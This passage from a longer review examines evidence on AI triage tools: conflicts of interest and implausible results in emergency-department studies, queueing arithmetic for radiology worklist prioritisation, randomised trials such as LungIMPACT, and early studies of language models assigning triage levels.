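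Six of the analysis's eight authors have ties to Danaher, the group that owns TriageGO. Levin and Hinson work for Danaher Diagnostics and are entitled to royalties from the tool. Two more were employees of Danaher companies, and another two, including Andrew Taylor, who led the original study, have research funding from a Danaher company. Danaher also paid for the analysis. But the spreadsheet is public, so a hospital can replace every assumption with its own figures before it negotiates a price.

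### The Istanbul study

Much stronger claims come from a study at Esenyurt Necmi Kadıoğlu State Hospital in Istanbul, which sees about 3,000 emergency patients a day. Boğa, who has no ties to the developers, compared Infermedica with the ESI and the Manchester scale in 18,000 adults over 23 days in October 2024, with 6,000 patients in each group. Patients in the Infermedica group waited an average of 15 minutes for a physician, compared with 25 in the ESI group and 35 in the Manchester group. Complications occurred in 4.4% of them, compared with 7.2% and 10.3% in the ESI and Manchester groups respectively. Their odds of dying in the department were 61% lower than in the Manchester group (odds ratio 0.39).

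This would be among the most important results in emergency medicine if a randomised trial had found it, so the first question is whether patients were randomly assigned to each system.

According to Boğa's abstract, a computer picked 18,000 eligible patients and divided them among the three triage systems, balancing age and sex. But the study excluded people who came back during the study period and people transferred elsewhere after treatment. Triage staff could not have known either of those things, so someone must have settled the final sample after the visits. Boğa calls the study observational in the discussion section. The ethics committee approved it in June 2025, seven months after the last patient, as an analysis of routine records with no intervention beyond standard care. But standard care at this hospital is a three-colour scale, and all three systems in the study were new to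 it.

It is also unclear how much the tool influenced care. Nurses trained in all three systems and were told to use the one assigned to each patient, so Infermedica's recommendation presumably set the priority for patients assigned to it. But all 18,000 patients were waiting for the same physicians, so the department needed some rule for ranking a Manchester "yellow" against an ESI level 3. Boğa does not describe such a rule or report how often nurses overrode Infermedica.

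The strongest reason for doubt is the difference between the groups. Boğa used vital signs, symptoms and preliminary diagnoses to classify all patients as being in good, moderate or poor condition, with the same definitions for all three systems. Random allocation should have put nearly equal numbers of patients in poor condition into each group, but there were 593 in the Infermedica group, 613 in the ESI group and 1,198 in the Manchester group. Chance doesn't produce a gap that size among 6,000 patients. Either the Manchester group was much sicker on arrival, so more of them would have died under any system, or the triage system influenced the classification, so it can't show that the groups were alike. The statistical models adjusted for vital signs and other illnesses, but adjustment doesn't correct well for differences this large.

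The number of deaths is hard to believe as well. The width of an odds ratio's confidence interval depends mainly on how many people died, and the reported interval of 0.32 to 0.47 implies roughly 375 deaths in the Manchester group (about 6%) and 150 in the Infermedica group (about 2.5%). Boğa excluded patients with unstable vital signs and those needing immediate lifesaving treatment. In California, where the sickest patients were included, only about 3% of visits involved critical treatment of any kind. The Istanbul sample was fairly old, with nearly 30% of patients aged 66 to 85, but age can't plausibly explain why one in 16 stable patients would die before leaving the department.

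If the death figures are correct, a better triage system would have had to prevent more than half of the deaths by getting patients to a physician 20 minutes sooner. Some conditions, such as cardiac arrest and severe allergic reactions, are that sensitive to delay, but Boğa excluded patients who had them.

Other results are also inconsistent. Two emergency physicians checked 300 charts from each group for triage errors and found error rates of 0.93%, 2.17% and 2.70%, or about three, seven and eight charts. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, but the article calls them highly significant because it treats the errors as if the physicians had reviewed all 6,000 charts in each group. The satisfaction scores are unusually neat for a survey of thousands of people who had just left a crowded emergency department. They averaged 9.0, 8.0 and 7.0 out of 10, with no score below 8 in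 the Infermedica group and none above 9 in the ESI group.

An odds ratio of 0.39 is not a plausible effect for a triage tool. Boğa repeatedly warns against reading the results as cause and effect, but the warning should go further. The study shouldn't count as evidence that AI triage saves lives until someone independent has examined the raw data.

### Eleven minutes from a checklist

If the time saved at Yale came from moving simple cases out of the queue for beds, a department might manage that without running any prediction software. The Mayo Clinic in Arizona tried it. Feizi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Vertical Patient Streaming in Emergency Departments*, studied an area where physicians see patients who can sit in a chair. A visit there takes 15 to 20 minutes, and patients return to the waiting room until their test results are ready. Physicians had been choosing these patients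 at their own discretion. The new rule made the choice for them:

- Patients at levels 4 and 5 go to the chair area, with priority.
- Patients at level 3 go there only if the complaint concerns the skin, the eyes or the urinary tract. The others wait for a bed.
- Patients at levels 1 and 2 go to a bed.
- When the department is over capacity, a patient who is due for a bed can start in the chair area if nobody is queuing for it.

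The researchers used machine learning to help write the rule. They trained a model on nearly 50,000 past visits to predict which patients would need a bed (AUC 0.846). They combined it with a mathematical model of queues to find the routing that would keep stays shortest, then fitted a small decision tree to the results. The tree's routing differed from the full calculation in only 4.3% of cases. Connecting the model to the hospital's record system would have required a lot of money and reorganisation, so the team taught staff to use the tree instead.

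The researchers compared about five weeks before a training period with about five weeks after it, in the spring of 2024. Among 11,015 patients, the mean length of stay fell 4.2%, from 258.7 minutes to 248.0. The estimate ranged from 2.9% to 4.6%, depending on how the researchers matched and adjusted the two groups. The share of patients who came back within 72 hours, a rough sign of missed diagnoses, stayed at 3.8% to 3.9%. According to a release from INFORMS, which publishes the journal, the rule needed no additional staff, equipment or software (*Simple Triage Protocol Cuts ER Wait Times Without Adding Beds or Staff*, 2026).

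The main weakness of this study, as of Yale's, is that it compares two periods without a separate control group. The department had also only just opened, so its staff would probably have become quicker with practice, and three weeks of training on patient flow may have helped regardless of the rule. However, the patients in the two periods were very similar in age, triage level and tests received, and the periods were only weeks apart.

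At face value, the checklist shortened stays by about 4% and TriageGO by about 5%. These figures don't show which approach is better, because the hospitals differ and one study reports means while the other reports medians. But a department probably doesn't need a live risk-score tool to get a saving of this size. A hospital whose main problem is level-3 patients waiting for beds should try a routing rule first, because it takes a few weeks of training and anyone can read it and object to it.

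The Mayo checklist wouldn't suit every department. In the researchers' simulations, both the chair area and an ordinary fast track were overwhelmed when most patients had minor problems, and placing a physician at the triage desk worked better. The checklist also relies on the level the nurse assigns. If a nurse puts a patient with early sepsis at level 4, the checklist sends that patient to a chair. TriageGO can recommend a different level, and the checklist isn't designed to produce an improvement like TriageGO's rise in recognised critical patients from 78.8% to 83.1%. A paid tool should therefore be judged more on whether it reduces missed emergencies than on how much time it saves.

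### How few tools have faced a live test

Few studies have tested AI tools on new patients in emergency departments. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of tools that had reached implementation, clinical integration or performance testing. Of the 20 studies that reported some form of evaluation, eight tested a tool live or prospectively, meaning on new patients as they arrived. Seven used only past records. The rest mostly collected clinicians' opinions or looked back at a tool's use after its launch.

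The count of eight is probably too high for triage alone, because the review covers every kind of decision support, and nearly half of the tools dealt with diagnosis and immediate treatment. The review's search ended in February 2025, the same month Taylor and colleagues published their results.

A prospective test of a triage tool does not necessarily change patients' care. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* describes a two-month study at seven New York hospitals. Researchers compared a model's predictions of admission with those of more than 500 nurses over nearly 50,000 visits. This was a sound test of accuracy on new patients, but it did not establish whether predicting admissions earlier would get patients a bed sooner.

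For triage alone, *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (Abdalhalim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) includes six studies, none of them randomised. Only two of the tools ran in real time. One, in South Korea, turned nurses' spoken notes into text and made documentation 19% faster across 1,063 triage assessments, but it didn't rank patients by urgency. The other, in China, was a prediction model with a mistriage rate of 0.9%, against 1.2% for the usual system. According to the review's summary, machine learning cut mistriage by up to 8.9%, but that figure appears to be an error, because the review's table lists 8.9% as the undertriage rate of a symptom app for patients.

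Randomising individual patients exaggerates a triage tool's benefit, because patients in one waiting room compete for the same beds. If the tool moves one patient up, the patients without it move down. Randomising whole departments is a better approach. In a stepped-wedge trial, every department starts without the tool and adopts it on a randomly assigned date, so during the rollout some have it and others don't. Researchers can then separate the tool's effect from that of a mild winter or the end of a pandemic. A team in Brazil has chosen this design, randomising cities instead of departments, to test software that helps physicians read chest X-rays (*AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*).

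Yale staggered the launches in its three departments over almost two years, so a randomized trial would have required little more than choosing the launch dates at random. Three departments would have been too few for a precise answer, but Kaiser Permanente is preparing its own tool for 21, which is enough.

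## Reordering the queue of scans: the arithmetic and the measured savings

Unlike the risk-score tools in emergency departments, worklist tools have been tested in randomised trials. Their task is also simpler, because most look for only one kind of urgent finding, such as bleeding inside the skull, a collapsed lung or a large-vessel stroke, in which a clot blocks one of the brain's main arteries. Some tools move the scan up the radiologist's reading list, some send an alert, and some do both. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first such tool, for large-vessel stroke, in 2018. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) reports that the FDA had cleared more than 87 by late 2025.

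Moving one scan up the queue makes others wait longer, because radiologists still read at the same speed. The benefit depends on how long the queue is, how often the tool's flags are right, and whether anyone can act on an earlier report. The last of these can't be calculated from what happens in the reading room.

### Flagged scans first

FDA researchers worked out the arithmetic. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, treat the reading room as a queue with three basic quantities:

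- The arrival rate, λ, is the average number of scans that come in per minute. They arrive at random.
- The average reading time, *T*, is how long the radiologist needs for one scan. The reading rate is 1/*T*.
- The load, ρ = λ × *T*, is the share of the radiologist's time that reading takes up.

Suppose one radiologist reads a scan in 10 minutes on average and 4.8 scans arrive per hour, so the radiologist is busy 80% of the time (a load of 0.8). One patient in ten has the disease the tool is designed to detect. The tool has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%. Scans with and without the disease take equally long to read. When a flagged scan arrives while the radiologist is reading an unflagged one, the radiologist switches to the flagged scan and finishes the unflagged one later.

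Without the tool, the radiologist reads scans in order of arrival, and the average wait is

*W* = *T* × ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 40 minutes.

The fraction ρ / (1 − ρ) is the average number of scans ahead of a new one, here four, and each takes about 10 minutes. The radiologist is idle for a fifth of the day, but a queue still forms because scans arrive in bunches and some take much longer than others.

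With the tool, the share of scans it flags is

*f* = 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.11 = 0.194.

The first part is the patients with the disease whom the tool catches, and the second is the false flags. Flagged scans therefore create a load of ρ₊ = 0.194 × 0.8 = 0.155. They wait only for one another, so their average wait is

*W*₊ = *T* × ρ₊ / (1 − ρ₊) = 10 × 0.155 / 0.845 = 1.8 minutes.

Unflagged scans wait for everything already ahead of them, and also for any flagged scan that arrives in the meantime. Thompson and colleagues calculate this wait with an approximation that can handle more complicated reading rooms. In this simple case a standard formula gives the same average:

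*W*₋ = *T* / [(1 − ρ₊)(1 − ρ)] − *T* = 10 / (0.845 × 0.2) − 10 = 49.2 minutes.

The tool flags 95% of patients with the disease, who wait an average of 1.8 minutes, and misses the other 5%, who wait an average of 49.2 minutes. The average wait for all patients with the disease is therefore 0.95 × 1.8 + 0.05 × 49.2 = 4.2 minutes, about 36 minutes less than before. But the patients it misses wait 9 minutes longer than they would without the tool.

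The average wait across all patients stays at 40 minutes (0.194 × 1.8 + 0.806 × 49.2), because the radiologist does the same work in a different order. The paper's text gives a saving of about an hour for diseased patients, which can't be right for these inputs, since the average wait before reordering is only 40 minutes. The paper's summary chart shows a saving of roughly 36 minutes for almost identical settings, which agrees with the formulas.

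In every 1,000 scans, the 194 flagged ones are read about 7,400 minutes sooner in total, and the 806 unflagged ones are delayed by the same total, or about nine minutes each. Of the flagged scans, 95 show the disease and 99 are false alarms, so slightly more than half of the time saved goes to patients who don't have the disease. Reordering is still reasonable if the disease is a stroke and the other patients can safely wait nine more minutes, but it is harder to justify if some of them also have something urgent.

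### When there is time to save

The same formulas give very different results in quiet and busy departments. All waits in the table are averages in minutes.

| Load | Everyone, no tool | Flagged | Not flagged | Diseased patients, with tool | Extra wait if the tool misses the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 12.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 40.0 | 1.8 | 49.2 | 4.2 | 9.2 |
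| 0.9 | 90.0 | 2.1 | 111.2 | 7.6 | 21.2 |

The tool saves a diseased patient about three minutes at a load of 0.3 and 82 minutes at 0.9, but the penalty for a missed patient also grows as the load rises. A hospital that buys a worklist tool because its radiologists are overwhelmed will therefore see both the largest time savings and the largest penalties for missed patients.

Adding staff also leaves less waiting for the tool to remove. When two radiologists share a list and are each busy 80% of the time, scans wait about 18 minutes on average instead of 40, because a scan can go to whoever finishes first. Thompson and colleagues conclude that these tools are most effective in busy, short-staffed departments. This also suggests that hiring a second radiologist would provide some of the same time savings to every patient, flagged or not.

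The assumption that radiologists interrupt their reading for a newly flagged scan favours the tool, because many would rather finish the current scan first. If they did so in the worked example, flagged scans would wait 9.5 minutes instead of 1.8, and the saving for diseased patients would drop from 36 minutes to 29. Mastrianni and colleagues, whose newer version of the model covers both practices, likewise found savings about 1.25 times as large with interruptions at a load of 0.8.

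Some patients never enter the ordinary queue, because an emergency physician who suspects a stroke can telephone the radiologist and ask for an immediate reading. Thompson and colleagues include these cases in the model, where the radiologist reads them first with or without the tool. They find that the time saved for everyone else barely changes, even if half of all scans jump the queue this way. But the patients physicians call about are probably those most likely to have the disease. The tool can help only the others, whose physicians did not suspect it strongly enough to call. These patients may be few, although they would otherwise wait longest.

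Weissflog, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, found sensitivities from 68.2% to 99.7% across 32 studies of commercial software for brain haemorrhage. At 68.2%, with the other inputs unchanged, the average saving for patients with the disease falls from 36 minutes to 24, and the almost one-third whom the tool misses wait nearly 8 minutes longer than they would without it. Only about a fifth of the studies were prospective, so a hospital can't assume that its own tool's sensitivity will be near the top of the range.

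False flags lengthen the wait for patients whom the tool misses. If specificity fell from 89% to 50%, the tool would flag more than half of all scans. Diseased patients would still wait only 11 minutes on average, but those the tool missed would wait 79 minutes, nearly twice as long as with no tool. If the threshold is so low that the tool flags every scan, or so high that it flags none, the queue returns to order of arrival. The best threshold is somewhere in between and depends on which patients' waiting times the hospital counts.

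### Urgent patients whom no tool is looking for

This first version of the model classes everyone without the target disease as non-diseased, but in a real reading list some of those patients have a different emergency.

Mastrianni and colleagues, who also work at the FDA, extended the model to several tools and diseases. Their main example is a list of brain scans, of which 30% are CT angiograms, which show the arteries, and 70% are plain CT scans. It contains three urgent conditions:

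- Large-vessel stroke, in 12.5% of the angiograms. A tool looks for it.
- Subdural haemorrhage, which is bleeding between the brain and its outer covering, in 21% of the plain scans. A second tool looks for it.
- Subarachnoid haemorrhage, which often comes from a burst aneurysm, in 5.3% of the plain scans. No tool looks for it.

Both tools are as accurate as the average FDA-cleared device, with sensitivity and specificity of 91% to 94%. One radiologist takes 30 minutes per scan, and the load is again 0.8, so without the tools every patient waits two hours on average.

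With both tools running, the formulas give an average wait of 18 minutes for large-vessel stroke and 16 minutes for subdural haemorrhage. Patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage would wait 144 minutes, 24 minutes longer than before. About 37 of every 1,000 patients on the list would have this condition, as many as have large-vessel stroke. A hospital that measured only the two targeted conditions would find savings of more than 100 minutes for each and miss the longer wait for subarachnoid haemorrhage.

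The delay grows with the number of false flags. In a simpler version with only the stroke tool, Mastrianni and colleagues found that the saving for stroke patients peaked when the tool wrongly flagged about 20% of the angiograms without a stroke, more than twice the average rate for cleared devices. At that setting, patients with subdural haemorrhage waited up to 15 minutes longer, and with still more false flags their delay rose to about 50 minutes. A developer who tunes a tool only to shorten the wait for patients with the disease it detects will therefore tend to choose a threshold that makes other patients wait longer.

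False flags can also help patients with conditions the tool doesn't target. The subdural tool reads every plain scan, so lowering its threshold makes it wrongly flag more scans that show a subarachnoid haemorrhage. Those scans move up the list, and at a low enough threshold these patients wait less than they would without the tool. Hospitals shouldn't rely on this, but it shows that a tool's effect on such patients depends partly on which scans it reads.

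Hospitals can also rank the flags, so that the radiologist reads a suspected large-vessel stroke before a suspected subdural haemorrhage. With the inputs above, this saves stroke patients about 5 more minutes and delays subdural patients by less than 2. It doesn't help subarachnoid patients, who are behind both groups with or without the ranking. A third tool would help them, but it would push patients with the next uncovered condition further back.

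The size of the delay is uncertain. Waits in the model are proportional to the reading time, so at 10 minutes per scan the 24-minute delay would fall to 8. The choice of neglected condition is also artificial, because most of the commercial tools that Weissflog and colleagues list detect bleeding anywhere inside the skull, not just subdural bleeding. A brain infection or a tumour with dangerous swelling might be a more realistic example. Mastrianni and colleagues had no hospital data to check the several-tool version against, although the FDA team tested the single-tool version on real records. Some delay is still hard to avoid, because moving some scans forward must move others back.

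A limit on waiting time partly protects patients whom the tool misses and those with a condition it doesn't cover. *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a simulation based on the workflow of a university hospital, proposes a maximum wait, after which an unflagged X-ray goes to the front of the list. The limit works less well on the busiest days, when many scans reach it together and delay the flagged ones. *When AI Is Not Enough* (2025), an operations paper about radiologists' oversight of such tools, also raises concern about delays to scans that a tool classes as negative.

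A hospital can estimate these delays before it buys a tool. The FDA team's software is free, and a radiology department can obtain the inputs: scans per hour, reading times, the accuracy of the tools and how common each urgent condition is, including those that no tool covers.

### Ranking by the cost of waiting

Current worklist tools decide whether a scan shows a particular condition, and the condition determines the scan's place in the queue. Simrita Singh, Itai Gurvich and Jan Van Mieghem, who study operations, asked in *Feature-Driven Priority Queuing* (*Operations Research*) whether a program should skip the diagnosis and choose the place directly. Kellogg Insight's *How a Different AI Approach Can Cut the Queue* (2026) summarises the results.

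An invented example shows why the two methods can disagree. Suppose X-ray A has a 70% chance of being normal and a 30% chance of showing a collapsed lung, while X-ray B has a 90% chance of showing pneumonia and a 10% chance of being normal. Clinicians rate the harm from each minute of waiting at 1 point for a normal scan, 10 for pneumonia and 100 for a collapsed lung. A program that picks a diagnosis before ranking the scans labels A normal, its most likely diagnosis, and puts it behind B. But the expected harm from a minute's delay is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 100 = 30.7 points for A and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 for B. A should therefore be read first, even though it is probably normal.

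The label leaves out the 30% chance, which is needed to rank the scans. Singh, Gurvich and Van Mieghem proved that the two methods do equally well only when the program identifies every patient's condition without error, because the label then leaves nothing out. In all other cases, direct ranking leads to a lower total cost of waiting.

The researchers measured the reduction using 112,120 chest X-rays. With clinicians' help, they ranked the urgency of 13 lung conditions, and they trained the same image-recognition network in both ways. Each version sorted the X-rays into four queues, from critical to routine. In a simulated radiology department, direct ranking cut the total cost of waiting by more than 30%.

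That figure is a reduction in waiting time weighted by urgency, not in the average wait. If all X-rays take equally long to read, reordering can't change the average wait, as the worked example showed, so the gain comes from giving the most urgent patients the shortest waits. The saving also depends on the weights, so a department whose clinicians thought a collapsed lung was only 5 times as urgent as pneumonia would get a different ranking and saving.

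Existing kinds of tool can probably provide some of the advantage. A tool that looks for one condition can already account for the harm of a miss by flagging at a low probability, as risk-score tools do with the threshold 1/(1 + *R*). With two groups of patients and a well-chosen threshold, diagnosing first is only slightly worse than ranking directly. Direct ranking should help more when one list contains many conditions of differing urgency, because separate thresholds become hard to balance. In principle, it could also help with emergencies that single-condition tools don't target, because the program would be trained on urgency in general, though only for conditions whose urgency someone had specified.

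A direct ranking is harder for radiologists to check. They can look for a "suspected collapsed lung" and dismiss the flag in seconds, but a bare priority of "critical" gives them nothing specific to look for. Nobody has yet shown that radiologists would keep following such a ranking after a run of scans that turned out to be normal, and a simulation can't test this.

### Time to report

Measured savings are harder to interpret than modelled ones, partly because researchers start and stop the clock at different moments.

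*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) describes a study from Changi General Hospital in Singapore in which eight radiologists read 1,054 chest X-rays twice. They first read them in order of arrival, without AI. At least four weeks later, they read them again from a list that AI had sorted into four levels of urgency. The median turnaround for critical X-rays fell 97%, from 563 minutes to 19.

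Reordering can't account for most of this. If only the order had changed, normal X-rays, which the new list put last, should have taken longer, but their time fell from 672 minutes to 64. The second session also introduced a tool that drafted the reports, which cut the median time for opening, reading and finalising an X-ray from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. Sridharan and colleagues say they can't separate the two effects. The best clue to the effect of reordering alone is that critical X-rays in the second session were finished about 45 minutes before normal ones.

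Another difficulty is that timing started when the radiologist began a reading session, not when the patient had the X-ray. Eight radiologists sharing 1,054 X-rays at two minutes each would need between four and five hours apiece, so a median of 11 hours from the start of a session suggests that the timing in the first session included other work or breaks. There were only 28 critical X-rays. And because the second session used saved X-rays that the same radiologists had already reported, no patient could have received treatment sooner. The study supports the claim that radiologists can work quickly from a sorted list with drafted reports, but 97% is not an estimate of the time a worklist tool saves.

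For brain haemorrhage, a comparison from Turkey has the same weakness to a greater degree. Damar, Yaman and Gokdemir (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, examined 375 emergency brain scans. The software produced a result in 11.9 minutes on average, and the radiologists' signed reports took 70.9. The software's time covered only processing, while the radiologists' time included waiting in the queue, other work and dictation. Damar and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures aren't equivalent, but in the abstract they describe the difference as a significant reduction in interpretation time. The software saved the radiologists no time, because they never saw its results.

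The 11.9-minute figure is still useful because the queueing model assumes that a flag appears as soon as a scan arrives. If the flag takes 12 minutes, the delay cancels part of the saving in a busy department. In a quiet department, where scans wait four minutes on average, the radiologist will usually have opened the scan before the flag appears.

The tool missed 14 of the study's 235 haemorrhages and would leave those patients at the back of the queue. Most of the missed bleeds were small, such as layers of blood less than 5 millimetres thick, and a longer wait may do less harm to these patients than to those with large bleeds. But two of the 14 had epidural haemorrhages, which can expand quickly and are among the bleeds for which early surgery matters most. The share of flags that are correct would also fall where haemorrhages are less common. It was 93% in the study, where nearly 63%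 of patients had a haemorrhage, but would be only 46% with the same accuracy and a haemorrhage in one scan out of ten. Wrong flags take up places at the front of the queue and can mislead the radiologist who reads the scan.

Other evidence on brain haemorrhage is less favourable. In Radiology Business' *Radiologists debate the merits of AI for work list triage*, Tanwar and Bodduluri oppose worklist tools, citing a lack of improved speed when AI is used to detect bleeding on CT. They also argue that long reading lists are becoming less common as imaging groups offer faster reports. The model would predict little time saved where lists are short, since those scans already have little wait. On the other side, Sowmya Mahalingam and Melissa Davis stress that each practice needs to know a tool's strengths and weaknesses before judging whether it is worth its cost.

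Results for one type of scan also do not carry over to another. Sridharan and colleagues cite a study in which an AI worklist shortened the time to diagnosis of pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, when it appeared on a CT scan done for another reason. Because nobody suspects these clots, nobody phones the radiologist to have the scan read sooner, and it could wait a long time in an ordinary queue. They also cite a randomised trial of AI-assisted reading of chest X-rays in emergency patients with breathing problems, which found no significant gain in efficiency, and a study of prostate scans in which the work took longer with AI. Those last two studies tested help with reading scans rather than reordering the queue, but departments often buy both in one package.

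### Time to treatment, and patients' health

An earlier analysis of stroke trials found that for every 15 minutes sooner that treatment began, 3.9% of patients ended up with less disability. Thompson and colleagues use this figure to estimate that a well-tuned tool in a busy hospital, saving roughly 40 minutes, would leave about 11% of large-vessel stroke patients less disabled. The estimate assumes that treatment starts a minute earlier for every minute saved in the reading queue. This is true if the team that removes the clot needs 40 minutes to assemble and starts only after the report, but much of the saving disappears if a stroke physician looks at the scan without waiting for the report, or if the treatment room is occupied.

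*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (2023), by Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, reports a smaller saving from a randomised trial. Four stroke centres in the Houston area started using the detection software, which sent alerts to the stroke team's phones, on randomly assigned dates (a stepped-wedge design). Among 243 patients who had a clot removed, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by about 11 minutes.

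The trial found no clear difference in how many patients regained their independence. Saving 11 minutes would leave about 3 in every 100 treated patients less disabled, by the conversion that Thompson and colleagues use, and a trial of 243 people is far too small to detect such an effect. A small benefit from faster clot removal is reasonable to expect because the link between delay and disability in stroke is well established, but this benefit is inferred from the time saved rather than measured in the trial.

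The alert probably mattered more than reordering the queue, because an alert lets the team that will carry out the treatment look at the images and prepare while the radiologist is still reading. A tool that only moves the scan up a list speeds up just one step.

LungIMPACT, the largest randomised trial of a worklist tool described here, shows what can happen in that case. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that general practitioners had requested at five NHS hospital trusts in England. AI software was available throughout, but moved suspicious X-rays up the list only on some days. The trial team randomly assigned weekdays, in blocks of two weeks, to prioritisation or routine care, according to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, an interview study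 of the trial's sites. The comparison therefore mainly tests the effect of reordering the queue.

| | Routine order | AI prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to X-ray report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| Median time to CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Median time to lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Median time to start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Reports came 13 hours sooner with prioritisation, but there was no clear change in anything measured after that. The small differences in the last two rows are well within what chance would produce. The share of cancers at each stage was similar in both groups, and 88 patients had a CT scan on the same day as the X-ray with prioritisation, compared with 84 without.

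Even the 13 hours may overstate the tool's benefit. Most X-rays waited more than a day for a report, so X-rays from prioritisation days and routine days were presumably in the same backlog. A flagged X-ray from a prioritisation day could then overtake those from a routine day and make the routine group slower. If the tool had only reordered X-rays within each day, some in the prioritised group would have waited longer, but that group's times were shorter across the whole range. Its quickest quarter had reports within 6.6 hours, compared with 15.8 in the routine group, and its slowest quarter began at 93 hours, compared with 99. Overtaking X-rays from routine days would explain this pattern, although faster work on prioritisation days could too.

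The lack of any later benefit is easier to explain, because patients in England waited a median of 15 days for a chest CT in April 2025. Saving half a day before a wait that long makes little difference, especially if the hospital books CT scans at fixed times. In an earlier study by members of the same team, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious findings for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. LungIMPACT's sites could also have reviewed flagged X-rays immediately, but the trial didn't require it.

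Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals using AI for chest X-rays from general practice should leave out worklist prioritisation. The evidence supports that for this setting, but it has little bearing on whether prioritisation helps patients with a collapsed lung in an emergency department, where a physician can act on the report within minutes.

LungIMPACT also suggests that finding a cancer may matter more than reading the X-ray early. Of the 558 patients with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that was reported as normal but that the AI classified as abnormal. Their diagnosis took a median of 106 days, compared with 38 days when both readings were abnormal. Catching even some of these cancers on a second look would have saved far more time than any change in the queue. That would require a great many second looks, because the AI and the radiology report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays. Expert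 reviewers examined 26,505 of these and found something that needed action in 4,994, or 19%. The article's headline figure of 6,750 appears to include the 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed.

Choosing which abnormalities to flag can reduce that burden but not remove it. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, researchers in Greater Manchester ran software that recognises 124 kinds of abnormality, without letting it affect care, and used the results to decide which ones should give an X-ray priority. Their best set of abnormalities had a sensitivity of 95.9%, counting only cancers visible on the X-ray, and an estimated specificity of 79.1%. If 0.6% of patients have lung cancer, as in LungIMPACT, such a tool would flag about one X-ray in five, and one flagged patient in 37 would have the disease. A radiology department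 could read that many X-rays early, but a CT department with a 15-day wait could not scan all those patients that quickly, so someone would still have to read the X-rays and choose whom to scan first.

Triage tools can also rank patients waiting for a scan, instead of finished scans waiting for a radiologist. DI Europe's *AI-Driven Triage Shortens CT Delays for Urgent Emergency Cases* describes a Stanford model that does this for emergency CT. The researchers trained it on nearly 314,000 emergency department visits to predict, when a physician orders the scan, how likely it is to show something that needs action. In a simulation, patients with such findings reached the scanner sooner. The model works without an image, so it is likely to make more mistakes than a tool that reads one, and patients it ranks too low would wait longer for both the scan and the report. But where the scanner is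 the bottleneck, even a rough ranking of patients could save more time than an accurate ranking of finished scans.

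## Language models as triage assistants

A large language model works from text, whereas worklist tools analyze images and TriageGO uses a fixed list of inputs such as age and heart rate. Someone gives the model a triage note or conversation transcript, with an instruction (the prompt) to assign a level on the ESI or another scale, and the model returns a level, usually with a reason. Its developers have already trained it on a vast amount of general text, so a hospital can try it without first collecting years of its own visit records.

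### The prompt is part of the tool

Unlike a risk-score tool, which gives a probability and lets the hospital choose the threshold, a language model usually gives only a triage level, and that level can change with the wording of the note or the prompt. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, tried two prompts on 1,057 recorded conversations between triage nurses and patients in South Korea. DeepSeek V3 correctly sorted 62.7% of patients into urgent and non-urgent with a bare instruction, and 73.4% when the prompt added three worked examples and told it to avoid undertriage if in doubt. If a hospital edits its prompt, or a supplier updates the model, the old accuracy figure may no longer apply.

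Training a model on a hospital's own cases is optional, but it can help a lot. In *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026) trained small open models on about 1,250 cases from a Boston hospital. The smallest, a Llama model that can run on a hospital's own computers, matched the nurse's ESI level in 29% of test cases before training and 65% after. The best of the trained models beat Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no local training and which newer models have since replaced. Some of the gain may come from learning which levels are common, because 91% of the cases were at level 2 or 3. Also, the symptom descriptions came from discharge notes, which physicians write long after triage.

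### Agreement on completed records

In the first large test on real records, in 2024, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco gave GPT-4 the symptoms of two patients at a time. It picked the more urgent one in 89% of 10,000 pairs, according to Berthold (2024), in *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?*. GPT-4 is long out of date, and choosing the more urgent of two patients, such as one with a stroke and one with a broken wrist, is easier than assigning a triage level. When researchers at the same university gave GPT-5-mini pairs of children's notes, it chose correctly 73% of the time, and did better when the children's triage levels were further apart (Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*).

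Most later studies ask for a level and report weighted kappa, which measures how closely two sets of levels agree after allowing for chance. Each disagreement earns a penalty equal to the square of the distance between the levels: 1 point for one level, 4 for two, 9 for three and 16 for four. Then

κ = 1 − (average penalty) / (average penalty under random pairing).

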